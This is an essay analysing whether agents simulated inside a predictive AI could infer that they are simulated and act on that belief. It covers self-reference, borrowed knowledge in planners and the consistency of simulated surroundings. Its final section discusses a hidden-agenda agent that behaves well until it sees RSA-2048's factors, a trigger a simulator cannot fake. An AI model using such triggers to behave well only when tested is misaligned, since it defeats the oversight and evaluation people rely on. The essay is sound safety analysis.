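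A language model can correctly guess its situation without memory from one query to the next. In the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans, a researcher, describes a task that asks models to write at length about themselves and their situation. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024, guessed that it might be part of a study testing self-awareness. The question contained the clue, and training had given the model enough general knowledge to interpret it. Developers also train such models to describe themselves as AI systems, which gave it a starting point.

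Bengio and colleagues concede that a hidden agent could try to infer its situation from the bits of the question, and they suggest two precautions. The simpler one is to leave any reference to the AI out of the query. That won't always work for Ana, because her belief that officials consult a predictor may be part of what explains her memo, and a predictor that models how ministries work could infer that belief even if the query doesn't mention it. The other precaution is to stipulate in the query that the AI is sandboxed (cut off from the world). If Ana's model takes the stipulation into account, choosing B can't gain her anything through the forecast. She could still believe that a predictor is computing her, but her choice would no longer depend on that belief.

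The persistent-state argument has another problem when applied to modeled agents. Starting fresh with every query prevents memories from passing between queries, but an emulation can have plenty of memory within a single query. If the predictor simulates a month of Ana's thinking to answer one question, the simulated Ana can remember on the thirtieth day what she noticed on the first, even though the predictor erases everything afterwards. A coarse model needs even less memory, because the predictor can write the relevant probability into it at the start.

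A modeled agent can have a self-locating belief without a persistent state. Removing that state is still worthwhile because it prevents the agent from gathering evidence over hundreds of forecasts or carrying out a plan that takes several. Bengio and colleagues say that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into the next query would turn it into an agent, which they want to avoid. However, Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio, reports that Bengio has since extended the design to answer the objection that the world wants agents. If an agent built on the extended design carries information from one step to the next, the argument that relies on each query starting a fresh instance doesn't apply to it.

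### Self-reference is cheap and self-simulation is not

The modeled Ana can represent the predictor that is computing her, as long as she doesn't need to represent it completely. The predictor contains Ana, so a complete representation would have to include her, along with her representation of the predictor, and so on forever. Just referring to the predictor is easy, even though she is part of it.

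An English sentence can show how this works:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction will write out exactly that text. The sentence contains a copy of one half of itself and a procedure for reconstructing the whole, since it can't contain a full copy of itself.

In 1938 the mathematician Stephen Kleene proved that computer programs can do the same in general. Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, states his recursion theorem in modern terms. Take any program *p* that needs two inputs, the text of some program and some other data *d*. Then there is a program *p\** that needs only *d*, and does whatever *p* would have done if someone had also given it the text of *p\**:

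result of *p\** on *d* = result of *p* on (*p\**, *d*)

For example, suppose *p* compares its two inputs and prints 1 if they are identical and 0 if they aren't. The corresponding *p\** prints 1 when its input is its own text and 0 otherwise, so in a very thin sense it recognizes itself.

The proof uses the same trick as the English sentence. It starts with a helper program that takes a program text *q*, builds a new program by inserting *q* into *q* as a fixed input, and passes the new program's text to *p*. Inserting the helper's text into the helper gives a program that, when run, builds the text of "the helper with the helper inserted", which is its own text.

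This takes very little computational power. Jones describes a version by Bonfante and Greenbaum in a programming language that has no tests or loops and in which every program runs in constant time. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) points out that an AI agent, consisting of a trained model and the code that runs it, is also a finite string of bits, so the theorem applies to AI agents too.

Jones also reports a more direct method. Amtoft and colleagues added a symbol to a programming language whose value is always the text of the program currently running. The interpreter, which executes the program, already uses that text, so it can supply it on request. A predictor could supply a modeled Ana with a description of the predictor in much the same way. The theorem shows that self-referring programs exist, but it gives no reason to expect that a predictor would do this or that training will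 produce such a program. Understanding what a program does also takes much more than having its text.

Simulating oneself in full is much harder. Suppose Ana chooses by simulating the predictor to learn its forecast. The predictor's forecast depends on a simulation of Ana, who is simulating the predictor, so none of these simulations reaches an answer. Byrnes mentions the same regress for his oracle. Demski and Garrabrant describe it for two agents that each simulate the other to see what it will do, and add that a fully detailed self-model would have to be as big as the agent itself.

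Even a regress that ends can take a very long time to compute. Amtoft and colleagues used Kleene's construction to compute factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The program computed *n*! by running itself on *n* − 1, so the interpreter had to interpret itself at *n* levels, and the running time grew exponentially. If each level made the computation ten times slower, ten levels would make it ten billion times slower. The added symbol, together with a direct way of calling the interpreter, reduced the running time to linear. The factorial program stops at zero, but the regress between Ana and the predictor has no stopping point.

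Self-simulation isn't a logical contradiction, though. Wolpert (2025), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, uses Kleene's theorem to prove that we might be in a simulation that we ourselves are running on a computer. But a computer's step-by-step simulation of itself will not run ahead of the computer, so it wouldn't help Ana learn the forecast before the predictor has finished modeling her. Demski and Garrabrant discuss another approach, reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about machines equipped with the same device. The oracles answer at random where any definite answer would cause a paradox. The agents that use them need unlimited processing power.

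Ana doesn't need any of this. People have beliefs about themselves without simulating their own brains. As Byrnes says in the comments, a system could correctly believe that it is a world model running on some hardware without knowing which hardware. It could then look for news stories about AI projects to find out. The belief "a predictor is computing me, and officials will read the result" would be enough for Ana to start with.

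### One added variable

We can now build a coarse Ana whose behavior depends on this belief. Take the exp(βQ) model and add a variable *p*, the probability she assigns to the hypothesis that a predictor is computing her. Suppose she wants to save money. If she is at her desk, recommending plan A saves money and recommending B doesn't. If she is in the predictor, a forecast of A changes nothing, while a forecast of B alarms the officials into reopening the whole budget, which saves three times as much as plan A would have. The payoffs are invented:

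| Ana's recommendation | She is at her desk | A predictor is computing her |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1 | 0 |
| Plan B | 0 | 3 |

Averaging over the two possibilities gives

Q(A) = (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p

Q(B) = (1 − p) × 0 + p × 3 = 3p

Plan B is better when 3p is greater than 1 − p, which is when p is greater than 1/4. She doesn't have to think it likely that she is a simulation, because the payoff is larger if she is. With β = 2, the probability that she recommends A is

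P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(8p − 2))

This is 0.88 at p = 0 and falls to 0.77 at p = 0.1, 0.50 at p = 0.25, and 0.12 at p = 0.5.

This model meets all four requirements. The right-hand column represents a world with a predictor in it, *p* is the agent's self-locating belief, the predictor supplies the value of *p* as a prior, and the payoffs make her choice depend on *p*. The model contains no chain of reasoning, no memory and no description of how the predictor works. Adding one variable, with payoffs that depend on it, is enough to make the agent's behavior depend on whether she believes she is simulated.

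But it's doubtful that this model has detected its own situation, because the value of *p* is the same whether or not a predictor is really computing her. If the real Ana has read Bostrom, has p = 0.5, and sees the payoffs as the table gives them, she will probably recommend B. A model with p = 0.5 then forecasts her correctly. The belief is true only of the model, but the model has it only because Ana does.

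Suppose instead that the real Ana has never considered the idea, so her *p* is zero, but the predictor sets *p* = 1 in her model because a predictor is computing it. The model will recommend A less than 1% of the time, while the real Ana recommends it 88% of the time. A predictor that learns from data should correct this error, and even the milder error of *p* = 0.5. If Ana has faced the same payoffs three times and chosen A each time, that record is about 400 times more probable under *p* = 0 than under *p* = 0.5. The correction only works if the record includes choices where the belief would have made a difference. When the two columns of payoffs are the same, *p* has no effect on her choices, so they provide no evidence about it.

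In a slightly richer model, Ana could come closer to noticing that she is being simulated. Suppose she starts at *p* = 0.1 and observes something that is nine times as likely if a predictor is computing her as it is if she is at her desk. By Bayes' rule, her odds go from 1:9 to 1:1, so *p* rises to 0.5 and the probability of A falls from 0.77 to 0.12. Her belief now responds to evidence, as the hungry student's beliefs about food trucks did. If the observation is in fact more common inside the predictor, her belief also responds to her situation. But the predictor had to specify the hypothesis, the observation and the factor of nine, and the model couldn't have generated the hypothesis if the predictor had left it out.

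Dennett's test for the thermostat gives another reason to doubt that anything in this model thinks it is inside a predictor. Like the two-line model, this one could equally describe a driver, with *p* as the probability that a bridge is closed. But if the predictor uses these numbers for Ana with *p* = 0.5, the officials will read a forecast of 12% for plan A, whether or not anything in the model has had that thought.

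## The argument that coarse models lack the machinery

The coarse Ana with the added variable *p* acts on the belief that a predictor is computing her only because the predictor wrote that belief into her model. People who consider coarse models safe can build an argument on this:

1. An agent model can act on being simulated only if some part of it carries the belief that a predictor is computing it.
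2. A coarse model contains a goal, a degree of rationality and a short list of beliefs.
3. Nothing in a coarse model can add a belief to the list.

It follows that a coarse Ana will never act on being simulated unless the predictor puts that belief on her list.

The second premise is nearly true by definition. The third premise holds even for coarse models that learn, such as the hungry student in the food-truck study, who can't add to his three possibilities. If the building in front of him flickered, he would still draw conclusions only about lunch, while an emulation of a real student might start to wonder where he was.

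The argument rules out only a modeled Ana who comes up with the idea that she is simulated when the real Ana never has. It doesn't apply if the real Ana suspects this, since a good predictor would put her suspicion on the list.

This matters only if predictors use coarse models for most of the agents they predict. There are two reasons to expect they would.

### Skipping to the result

One reason comes from an online exchange about a plan by Thane Ruthenis, who works on agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they reason. In *Research Agenda* (2025), Ruthenis proposes to build a world model with no agent attached. The model would be powerful enough to yield, for example, a recipe for mind uploading, and people could read it like a large program. It should also be free of dangerous agents arising inside it.

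The plan relies on abstraction. To predict how one company will do, an analyst works out what the state of the economy means for that company, without doing the same for every other company. Ruthenis thinks this works because the universe is built so that, once you know a system's high-level state, learning about one of its low-level parts doesn't help you predict the others. If that holds for the ministry, a predictor that knows the budget and the minister's wishes can forecast Ana's memo without following the conversations on the other floors.

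A commenter objected that the world is full of agents, so a good model of the world has to model them, and some of those agents ought to act on the possibility that they are simulated. The commenter also raised the regress of a simulation that contains a copy of itself. Ruthenis replied with an analogy. The sine function equals an infinite sum:

sin(x) = x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + …

Ruthenis expects a world model made of abstractions to skip to the limit, just as people reason about sines without adding up infinitely many terms. As a result, Ruthenis expects that in many situations the potential troublemakers "would not be actually simulated at the level of gears".

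We can test the analogy with sin(100). The terms of the sum grow to about 10⁴² before they start to shrink, although the answer is only −0.506. But someone who knows that the sine repeats every 2π can subtract sixteen full turns from 100, which leaves −0.531, and three terms are then enough. The shortcut can save an enormous amount of work, but it requires a fact about the whole series, and without such a fact you have to add up the terms.

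For the regress between Ana and the predictor, such a fact may be available. In the earlier example of a forecast that affects its own accuracy, the chance of plan A was 0.5 + 0.3*q* when the published forecast was *q*. A predictor could work through this layer by layer, modeling an Ana who reacts to a forecast, then an Ana who reacts to the forecast about that Ana, and so on. It would get 65%, 69.5%, 70.9%, 71.3%. Or it could solve *q* = 0.5 + 0.3*q* and get 71.4% in one step, without modeling any nested Anas. It does need to know how strongly the forecast affects her recommendation, but if it learned this from records of other advisers, no part of the calculation has to think.

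Ruthenis also argued that an agent who breaks out of a simulation is a modeling error like any other, so a process good enough to catch smaller errors should catch this one. The commenter answered that some people already act as though they might be simulated, and an accurate model of them will do the same. The commenter seems right. Abstraction does not prevent this, because an abstract description of such a person includes the belief that they might be simulated.

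It is also unclear how much of the plan will work. Ruthenis divides it into three subproblems and describes the third, assembling suitable data, as "basically greenfield". The best evidence that abstraction can replace detail is that people routinely predict companies, elections and each other without simulating anyone's neurons.

### The cost of detail

The other reason to expect coarse models is that detailed ones take a lot of computing power to run. In the Scientist AI proposal, this is why a network would use chemistry rather than quantum physics to model large molecules. Bengio and colleagues explain that a detailed theory typically gives high probability to only a few of the possible observations. A network with too little computing power can't identify them, so it will underestimate how well the theory fits.

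Suppose the predictor has ten of Ana's past recommendations. A coarse model gives each of them a probability of 0.88, so the whole record gets 0.88¹⁰, or 0.28. An emulation of Ana, if the predictor could run it properly, would give each one 0.98 and the record 0.82. But the predictor can only run a rough approximation of the emulation, which gives each recommendation 0.7 and the record 0.03. The record is therefore about ten times as probable under the coarse model as under the approximation, even though the emulation is the better theory.

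A similar argument applies to models of an agent that include more thinking than the data require. Bengio and colleagues use it against theories with hidden agendas, which they expect to incur a "double penalty". First, a longer theory has a lower prior. Second, a network that uses computing power on something like a plan to take over the world has less left for its predictions, which get worse somewhere else. A model in which Ana spends her afternoon wondering whether she is in a computer adds much less unneeded thinking, but the same reasoning counts against it if the real Ana spends the afternoon on cost estimates.

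This pressure weakens as computers improve. Bengio and colleagues consider it an advantage of their design that more computing power brings its answers closer to the correct probabilities. But with enough computing power, the predictor could run the emulation of Ana properly, and the odds would then favor the emulation by about three to one, before taking its longer description into account. They also suggest letting the system spend extra time on a question by generating explanations and arguments before it answers. The predictor might then use more detail for some agents than for others, and more detail would be most useful where a wrong forecast does serious harm. That could well include advisers like Ana, since the government is about to act on the answer.

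The two arguments make it plausible that most modeled agents will be coarse most of the time. Are the coarse ones safe, as the three premises imply?

### Borrowed knowledge

The argument fails at its first premise. A belief can affect the modeled Ana's choice without being part of the model of Ana, because a coarse model doesn't determine her choice by itself. It specifies that Ana wants to save money, and the predictor then uses its own world model to work out which recommendation saves money. This brings in knowledge that Ana may not have, which we can call borrowed knowledge.

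Most borrowing is harmless. Dennett's method for taking the intentional stance starts by assuming that people believe the truths that matter to them, and a predictor that evaluates Ana's options at the actual prices does the same. Borrowing causes errors when the predictor uses information Ana doesn't have. If she missed Monday's email about the new prices, she still thinks plan B is cheaper. A predictor that evaluates her options at the new prices will put the probability that she chooses plan A at 88%, when it should be 12%.

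The predictor may also know that officials will read its forecast. Take the payoffs from the example with credence *p*, in which a real recommendation of A saves 1, while a forecast of B alarms the officials into reopening the budget and saves 3. To find out what a money-saving Ana would do, the predictor's planner tries out different outputs for the Ana model and looks at what follows from each. Since the output of the Ana model becomes the forecast, an output of A changes nothing and an output of B saves 3. That gives Q(A) = 0 and Q(B) = 3, and with β = 2,

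P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(6)) ≈ 0.002

The forecast for plan A has fallen from 0.88 to about 0.002. The earlier model gives the same result at *p* = 1, but the present model has no *p*. It still includes only Ana's desire to save money, and nothing about predictors. The mistake is in the planner, which varied the output of Ana's model when it should have varied the memo on the real Ana's desk. A richer agent would have a self-locating belief that determined which of the two she thought she was choosing, but here a detail of the planner's code determines it. As a result, the modeled Ana acts as if she were certain that she is simulated.

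A planner can also get this wrong while thinking about the right Ana. Suppose it estimates how much money the government saves in the cases where the real Ana recommends B. If forecasts are right nine times in ten, then in nine-tenths of those cases the officials had already read a forecast of B and reopened the budget. The planner therefore values B at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. It values A at 1.3, which is the 1 that A really saves plus 0.1 × 3 for the cases where the forecast was wrong. The probability of A is then about 6%. The planner has mistaken something that usually accompanies her recommendation for an effect of it. It could avoid this by holding the forecast fixed while it varies the memo. The officials' reaction then adds the same amount to both options, and the probability of A returns to 88%.

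Training would not remove these errors before officials start reading the forecasts, because until then the good planner and the bad one agree perfectly. After that, the evidence builds up fast. If Ana then recommends A three times in a row, her record is about 45 million times more probable under the correct calculation than under the one that gave 0.002. But by then the officials will have received three terrible forecasts, and they may have acted on them.

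Bengio and colleagues suggest a precaution that fits this problem well, which is to stipulate in the query that the AI is cut off from the world. An emulated Ana might not take the stipulation seriously, but it would necessarily affect a planner that works directly from the predictor's picture of the situation, because it changes that picture.

### Quarantine and the curse of knowledge

People have a similar problem when they predict each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) describes two main accounts of how they do it. According to simulation theory, people use their own minds as the model. To guess an opponent's next move in chess, I feed her beliefs and goals into my own decision-making and attribute the result to her. According to the rival account, theory-theory, I apply a body of mostly unconscious knowledge about how minds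 work.

Simulation theorists disagree about what makes one mental state a simulation of another. Susan Hurley held that the essential thing is reuse of the same mental machinery. On her view, if I use my visual system to picture a banana, I am simulating someone who sees one. The encyclopedia contrasts this with "Rosanna-the-Super-Reasoner", who produces the same image by reasoning from detailed knowledge of vision and so isn't simulating anyone in Hurley's sense. A predictor that plans for Ana with its general-purpose planner is reusing its own machinery, so in this respect it resembles the chess player, no matter how short its description of Ana is.

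Reuse has a known weakness. The philosopher Alvin Goldman explained egocentric bias, the tendency to attribute one's own beliefs to others, as a failure of quarantine, in which a person simulating someone else doesn't keep all her own beliefs out of the process. *Under Influence* (2016), a chapter in a collection on Goldman's work, argues that if people simulate this way, they should also mistake other people's beliefs for their own. A predictor would make the equivalent error if it modeled Ana's mistaken opinion that plan B is good value and then raised its own estimate of B's value.

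*The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (Birch and Bloom, 2007) reports the standard experiment on adults. Participants read about a girl, Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. While she is away, her sister Denise moves the violin to another container and rearranges all four containers, so that a red one now stands where the blue one was. Participants then estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container, in percentages that added up to 100. Vicki doesn't know that Denise moved the violin, so what participants know about its new location shouldn't affect their estimates.

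But participants' own knowledge did affect their predictions. Those who didn't know where the violin had gone gave, on average, a 23% chance that Vicki would look in the red container and a 71% chance that she would look in the blue one. Those who knew the violin was in the red container gave 34% and 59%. A third group knew it was in a purple container, which stood somewhere else, and their answers for the purple and blue containers didn't differ significantly from those of the first group. Birch and Bloom concluded that people's own knowledge distorts their predictions when they can find some excuse for it. Here, the excuse was that Vicki might look in the red container because it was standing in the right place.

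Each group in the original study had only about 50 people, and the effect shrank in larger studies. In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) ran seven experiments. In the largest, with more than 900 participants, knowing that the violin was in the red container raised the average for that container from 17% to 22%. Across all seven, they estimated the effect at 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original study.

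They also doubted that the experiment measures what it is supposed to. In one of their versions, people who knew that the violin was in the purple container gave the red one 31%, and people who read nothing about anyone moving the violin gave it 29%. Participants who didn't know where the violin had gone gave it 22%. Neither of the first two groups knew the violin to be in the red container, so such knowledge can't explain their higher numbers. Keeping track of two conflicting locations may just be confusing. *A curse of knowledge or a curse of uncertainty* raises a similar doubt in its title, though it still counts the intrusion of one's own knowledge as a common reason for poor perspective-taking.

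Some psychologists reject the simulation account altogether. In *Against Simulation*, Saxe (2005) argues that it doesn't fit the mistakes people make about each other's thoughts. Saxe thinks children and adults predict beliefs and decisions with an intuitive theory of the mind, much as they predict falling objects with an intuitive theory of physics. If so, a participant who is wrong about Vicki may just have a slightly wrong theory of what people know.

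The human results show that a predictor's quarantine can fail even when the task is simple and the thing to ignore is obvious. They don't measure how often it would fail in a machine, and the human errors are small. People still mostly expect Vicki to go to the blue container. But a small error may make a planner switch plans if the stakes on the other side are high enough. If the planner gives the consequences of the forecast a weight of only 10%, the calculation is the same as for *p* = 0.1, and plan A drops from 88% to 77%. At a weight of 25%, the two plans are level.

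### How much a competent agent has to know

A coarse model can avoid borrowing knowledge if it needs very little, as when it covers a single choice whose Q values somebody has typed in by hand. But a theorem in *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) suggests that this doesn't work for a model meant to predict what a competent agent would do about many different goals.

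Their setting is an environment with a limited number of states, in which each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. The agent can see the state it is in. Someone gives it a goal, which may be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, and it chooses actions. It doesn't have to be perfect, but its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe what such an agent would do for various goals can reconstruct the environment's probabilities from its choices alone. When δ is small and *n* is large, the error of the reconstruction shrinks roughly in proportion to

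δ/√n + 1/n

so agents that make fewer mistakes, or can handle longer tasks, must contain more accurate information about the world.

In the proof, the agent must choose between two goals that can't both be achieved. For example, a maintenance robot might have to choose between aiming for a repair to succeed at least *k* times in ten attempts and aiming for it to succeed fewer than *k* times. If the robot picks the first goal for every *k* up to six and the second from seven on, it must contain the information that repairs succeed about six times in ten, even if nothing inside it looks like a table of success rates.

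In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The reconstruction still had a low average error, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. A second theorem covers agents that only care about the immediate result of their next action. Nobody can infer anything about the environment from their behavior, because these agents don't need to know anything about it.

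Richens and colleagues describe their result as completing a set of three. Planning works out behavior from a world model and a goal. Inverse planning, which the food-truck study used, works out the goal from a world model and behavior. Richens and colleagues' procedure works out the world model from behavior and a goal.

Suppose the predictor can forecast what Ana would do about any of a thousand multi-step goals. If the real Ana is good at her job, an accurate forecast has to show her succeeding, so the calculation must contain a good deal of information about how the ministry works. A two-line description of Ana is too short to contain that information, so it has to be in the predictor's own planner, which fills in her Q values. A general model of a competent person can therefore hardly avoid borrowing heavily from the predictor, unless the predictor builds that person a separate world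 model.

The theorem requires such a model to contain only information about what follows from what, so it doesn't show that the model would know where it is. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that a world model is present in the agent's behavior, not how the agent uses it or what the agent knows. Imperfect agents can also lack information about rare events, and the effect of a forecast on the officials may well be one. The proof covers only environments that the agent can fully observe, and a ministry isn't fully observable.

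A variant of the theorem might help detect leaks. If an agent plans well by its own view of the world, even a mistaken one, the same procedure recovers that view. Someone could give the modeled Ana a long series of either-or goals and check whether her choices rely on facts the real Ana couldn't know, such as how officials react to forecasts she never sees.

### Limiting the planner to Ana's beliefs

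A defender of coarse models can answer the objection about borrowed knowledge by changing the planner. The predictor writes down what Ana believes, and the planner may use only what is on the list:

Q(a) = Σ b(w) × U(a, w)

Here *w* is a situation that Ana considers possible, b(w) is the probability she gives it, and U(a, w) is what she thinks action *a* would achieve in that situation. Borrowing means replacing b(w) with the predictor's own probabilities. If the list contains nothing about predictors, the modeled Ana plans as if she were at her desk, and the probability of A is 88% again. The argument from missing machinery works for a planner like this.

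Baker and colleagues' food-truck model is built this way, and it matched people's judgments better than the version whose student always knew the truth.

Keeping the beliefs of someone like Ana separate from the predictor's can make forecasts less accurate, because she knows many things that nobody would think to list. Suppose the contractor for plan A went bankrupt this morning and everyone at the ministry heard about it at lunch. The predictor has this information too, but the list of Ana's beliefs doesn't include it, so the planner doesn't use it. The forecast gives an 88% chance that she recommends plan A, when the actual chance is 12%. If something like this happens in one case in ten, she recommends A about 80% of the time overall, so the forecasts are eight points too high on average and far too high in those cases. A predictor that used its own knowledge to fill in hers would have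 got those cases right.

A longer list would reduce the error but take more computation. If the predictor is unsure about 20 of Ana's beliefs, each of which she either holds or doesn't, there are about a million combinations, and her best plan may differ from one to the next. The simplest way to reduce this work is to assume that Ana knows whatever the predictor knows. So the pressure to save computation, which was a reason to expect coarse models, is also a reason to expect them to borrow the predictor's knowledge. Pressure for accuracy also favors this borrowing whenever people mostly know the facts that matter to them.

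A compromise that sacrifices less accuracy would be to let the planner borrow everything except information about the predictor and its forecasts. Very few recommendations in a ministry depend on that information, so leaving it out should reduce accuracy only slightly. The loss would be large if Ana does think about predictors. If she gives a probability of 0.5 to being simulated and sees the payoffs as before, she recommends A 12% of the time, but the restricted planner would forecast 88%. The designers could let the planner borrow that belief for people like her. They would then know exactly which agent models contained it, which they could not know with an emulation.

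They would still have to make sure that the planner obeys the restriction. A programmer can check this in a program where the list and the planner are separate. A trained neural network may have neither, and if it reports that it modeled Ana as someone who wants to save money, we can't tell from the report what it used to work out how she would save it.

An outsider can still test for this by asking the predictor about Ana twice. In one version, officials will read the forecast an hour after she sends her memo. In the other, someone will delete the forecast unread. The real Ana doesn't know which will happen, and neither can affect a memo she has already sent, so the two forecasts should be the same. If the predictor gives plan A 88% in one version and 40% in the other, it has used something that Ana doesn't know.

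## Whether a detailed emulation would notice that it is simulated

An emulation of Ana's thinking, unlike a coarse model, could come up with the idea that a predictor is computing her. But to notice that it is simulated, it would also need to find something odd, and a good simulation might not contain anything odd.

Imagine a perfect emulation. It starts from Ana's exact state of mind, follows the same steps as her brain, and receives exactly the sights and sounds that reach her at her desk. Each moment leads to the next by the same rule:

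next state = f(current state, input)

Ana and the emulation share the rule f, the starting state and every input, so they share every later state. (If chance plays a part in thinking, they share the probabilities of each later state.) The emulation therefore can't notice anything that Ana doesn't, no matter how clever she is. It could have a thought that she wouldn't have only if its memories, reasoning or surroundings differed from hers.

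Adding detail to the agent model usually makes its memories and reasoning more like Ana's, but it doesn't make the surroundings more accurate, because those come from the predictor's model of the ministry.

### One prediction for the agent and the world

In *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, Jozdien (2022) considers asking a powerful generative model (a network that learns the patterns in its data and generates similar data) to simulate a superhuman AI safety researcher. Jozdien worries, among other things, that the simulated researcher might care about the real world outside the simulation. It could then behave well until it detected that people were about to use its work.

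A commenter on the post doubted that a simulated agent would ever discover it was simulated by spotting inconsistencies, because the predictor generates the agent and its surroundings together, as parts of one likely course of events. To predict that the agent notices an inconsistency, the predictor has to detect it too, and can then make a better prediction by removing it.

Suppose the predictor is simulating Ana's week and places Monday's budget meeting in a room on the third floor, but has the same room on the fourth floor on Wednesday. If the predictor has enough information to forecast that Ana will stop on the stairs in confusion, it also has enough to move the room back to the third floor. The real Ana won't be confused, because the real room will still be on the third floor.

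Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, similarly concludes that a simulated researcher named Alice should have no way to tell that she is in a simulation if the predictor models the world well no matter what people ask of it. Jermyn admits that a lot depends on this condition.

The commenter's argument works well for a predictor that compares whole weeks and picks a likely one. But many predictors work forward in time, and by Wednesday they have already fixed what happened on Monday. If such a predictor can't revise Monday, it has to continue from a record that contradicts itself, and Ana's confusion may then be the most likely continuation. Training may not prepare it for this, because a network that learns by predicting the next piece of real records never has to continue from its own mistakes during training.

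The argument is weaker still for detailed emulations. A predictor that emulates Ana step by step determines whether she notices the room only by running her, and by then it has already produced the room. Fixing a contradiction may also be much harder than detecting it. Two sevens in one row of a sudoku are easy to see, but working out which of them is wrong, and what else has to change, can take an hour.

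*Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) proposes two ways for the director of a simulation to deal with people who notice an anomaly. The director can edit their brains, or skip back a few seconds and rerun the scene in a way that avoids the anomaly. Bostrom was imagining a civilization with computers as massive as planets, which could keep track of the beliefs in every simulated brain. A predictor that emulates Ana's neurons would first have to work out from their activity that she has noticed something, because the neurons aren't labeled.

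An uncorrected flaw still might not make her suspect a simulation. Suppose Ana thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that she is simulated, and that a mix-up about floors is 50 times as likely in a simulation as in a real ministry, where people often misremember floors. One mix-up then raises the probability to one in 20,000. Four independent mix-ups would raise it to 86%, but they wouldn't seem independent to her, because after the second she would probably conclude that she was tired and misremembering.

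In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) thinks that even if we live in a simulation, misremembering, visual illusions and fraud explain reports of glitches better than real glitches would. He adds that our brains usually keep us from realizing that we are dreaming, even though dreams are full of fantastic anomalies.

### How good the surroundings have to be

Simulated surroundings can be convincing without being complete. Bostrom's 2003 paper requires only that simulated people notice nothing irregular as they go about their lives in normal ways. The simulator can leave out the inside of the Earth, store a distant star in a highly compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail when somebody looks through a microscope. The FAQ compares this to video games that draw only what a player can see. In the comments on Jermyn's post, a skeptic of large simulations pointed out that the AI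 system AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds. A predictor could likewise give Ana a view from her window without working out where each car is going.

Bostrom concludes that most of a simulation's computation would go to emulating the brains. He estimates that emulating one takes between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, while the human senses take in at most about 10⁸ bits per second. If he is right, a predictor with enough computing power to emulate Ana should have little trouble simulating a convincing office.

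This seems too optimistic for Ana's case. The figure of 10⁸ bits covers what reaches her senses, but not the computation needed to choose bits that fit together. Much of that computation concerns other people. In Bostrom's main example, a simulation of all human history, the simulator emulates everybody anyway, so Ana's colleagues require no extra computation. If the goal is only to predict Ana, the predictor has to decide how much computation to use on them. By Bostrom's figures, emulating Ana's brain for a week takes between 6 × 10¹⁹ and 6 × 10²² operations. Emulating the thirty people she talks to as well would take 31 times as many.

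Bostrom suggests that a simulator could save computing power by fully simulating only a small group, or a single person, and filling the rest of the world with "shadow-people", simulated just well enough that the fully simulated people notice nothing suspicious. But he says it isn't clear how much less computing power shadow-people would need. He also doubts that anything could behave exactly like a real human without being conscious.

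Shadow-people could take a lot of computation, because each fix that keeps them consistent makes them a little more like emulations. Suppose the predictor models the minister with the exp(βQ) formula, which has him favor plan B 88% of the time. This may be good enough for a single forecast. But suppose an emulated Ana asks him ten times which plan he prefers. If the formula draws a fresh answer each time, there is only a 28% chance that all ten agree, and if they don't, she would think he was ill. The predictor can fix this by storing his first answer, but then she asks for his reasons, and they have to fit what he said in the cabinet meeting last month.

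A two-line model of Ana would not detect the minister's erratic behavior, because it cannot process what he says. Whether an agent could notice that it is simulated therefore depends on how crude its surroundings are relative to the agent itself. A detailed emulation could notice if a predictor puts it in crude surroundings, but equally detailed surroundings would avoid this problem.

Predictors have a reason to model an agent in more detail than its surroundings. If officials ask about Ana, it makes sense to spend the computing power on simulating her. When the skeptic asked how fine-grained the simulations would be, Jermyn imagined that they would model human thought patterns with high fidelity and include some basic facts about the physical world, such as that human bodies are fragile, but would not model individual cells. The view that detailed agent models are the ones to worry about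 is therefore partly right, though the detail itself isn't the problem.

A predictor can avoid the mismatch by simulating less of Ana's life. If her recommendation depends mostly on the ten minutes in which she reads two cost estimates, the predictor can emulate just those ten minutes. It then has to simulate two convincing documents and a desk, but not the minister.

### Facts that are expensive to fake

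Bostrom makes an exception for computers, because people build them so that billions of tiny, unobserved events produce results that someone can check. If Ana adds up 400 cost items in a spreadsheet and then checks the total by hand, the two totals must match, so the predictor has to do the sum. That takes very little computing power, but other calculations take a great deal.

The usual example is RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Finding the primes would take an enormous amount of computation, but checking them takes one multiplication. Similarly, it takes a while to find the factors of 8,051 by hand, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

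Commenters on Jermyn's post used this to show how a simulated agent could outwit its simulator. Suppose Alice is secretly hostile and has decided to behave until she sees the factors of RSA-2048. A predictor that can't find the factors can't show them to her, so she behaves well in every simulation, however long it runs. Jermyn didn't think this counted as noticing a simulation, because being in a simulation doesn't in itself make the factors more or less likely to appear, and Alice has just chosen a trigger that never occurs there. One commenter replied that results that take a lot of computation do appear less often in a simulation, because its computing power is limited.

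The commenter is right, but the clue is informative mainly if Alice sees the correct factors of RSA-2048. She would then have good evidence that she is in the real world, or in a simulation with a very large budget. If she doesn't see them, she learns almost nothing, because most people in the real world never see them either.

A predictor could get around the problem by reasoning about the factors abstractly. It would leave out the digits, state that Alice has checked them and found them correct, and estimate what she would do next. For that step, it would be using a coarse model instead of the emulation. Jozdien similarly suggests writing into the question that somebody knows the factors, but warns that an agent who can be fooled about this may also have worse judgment about other things. RSA-2048 is also only one of many checks that an agent could use, so nobody can prepare for each of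 them separately.

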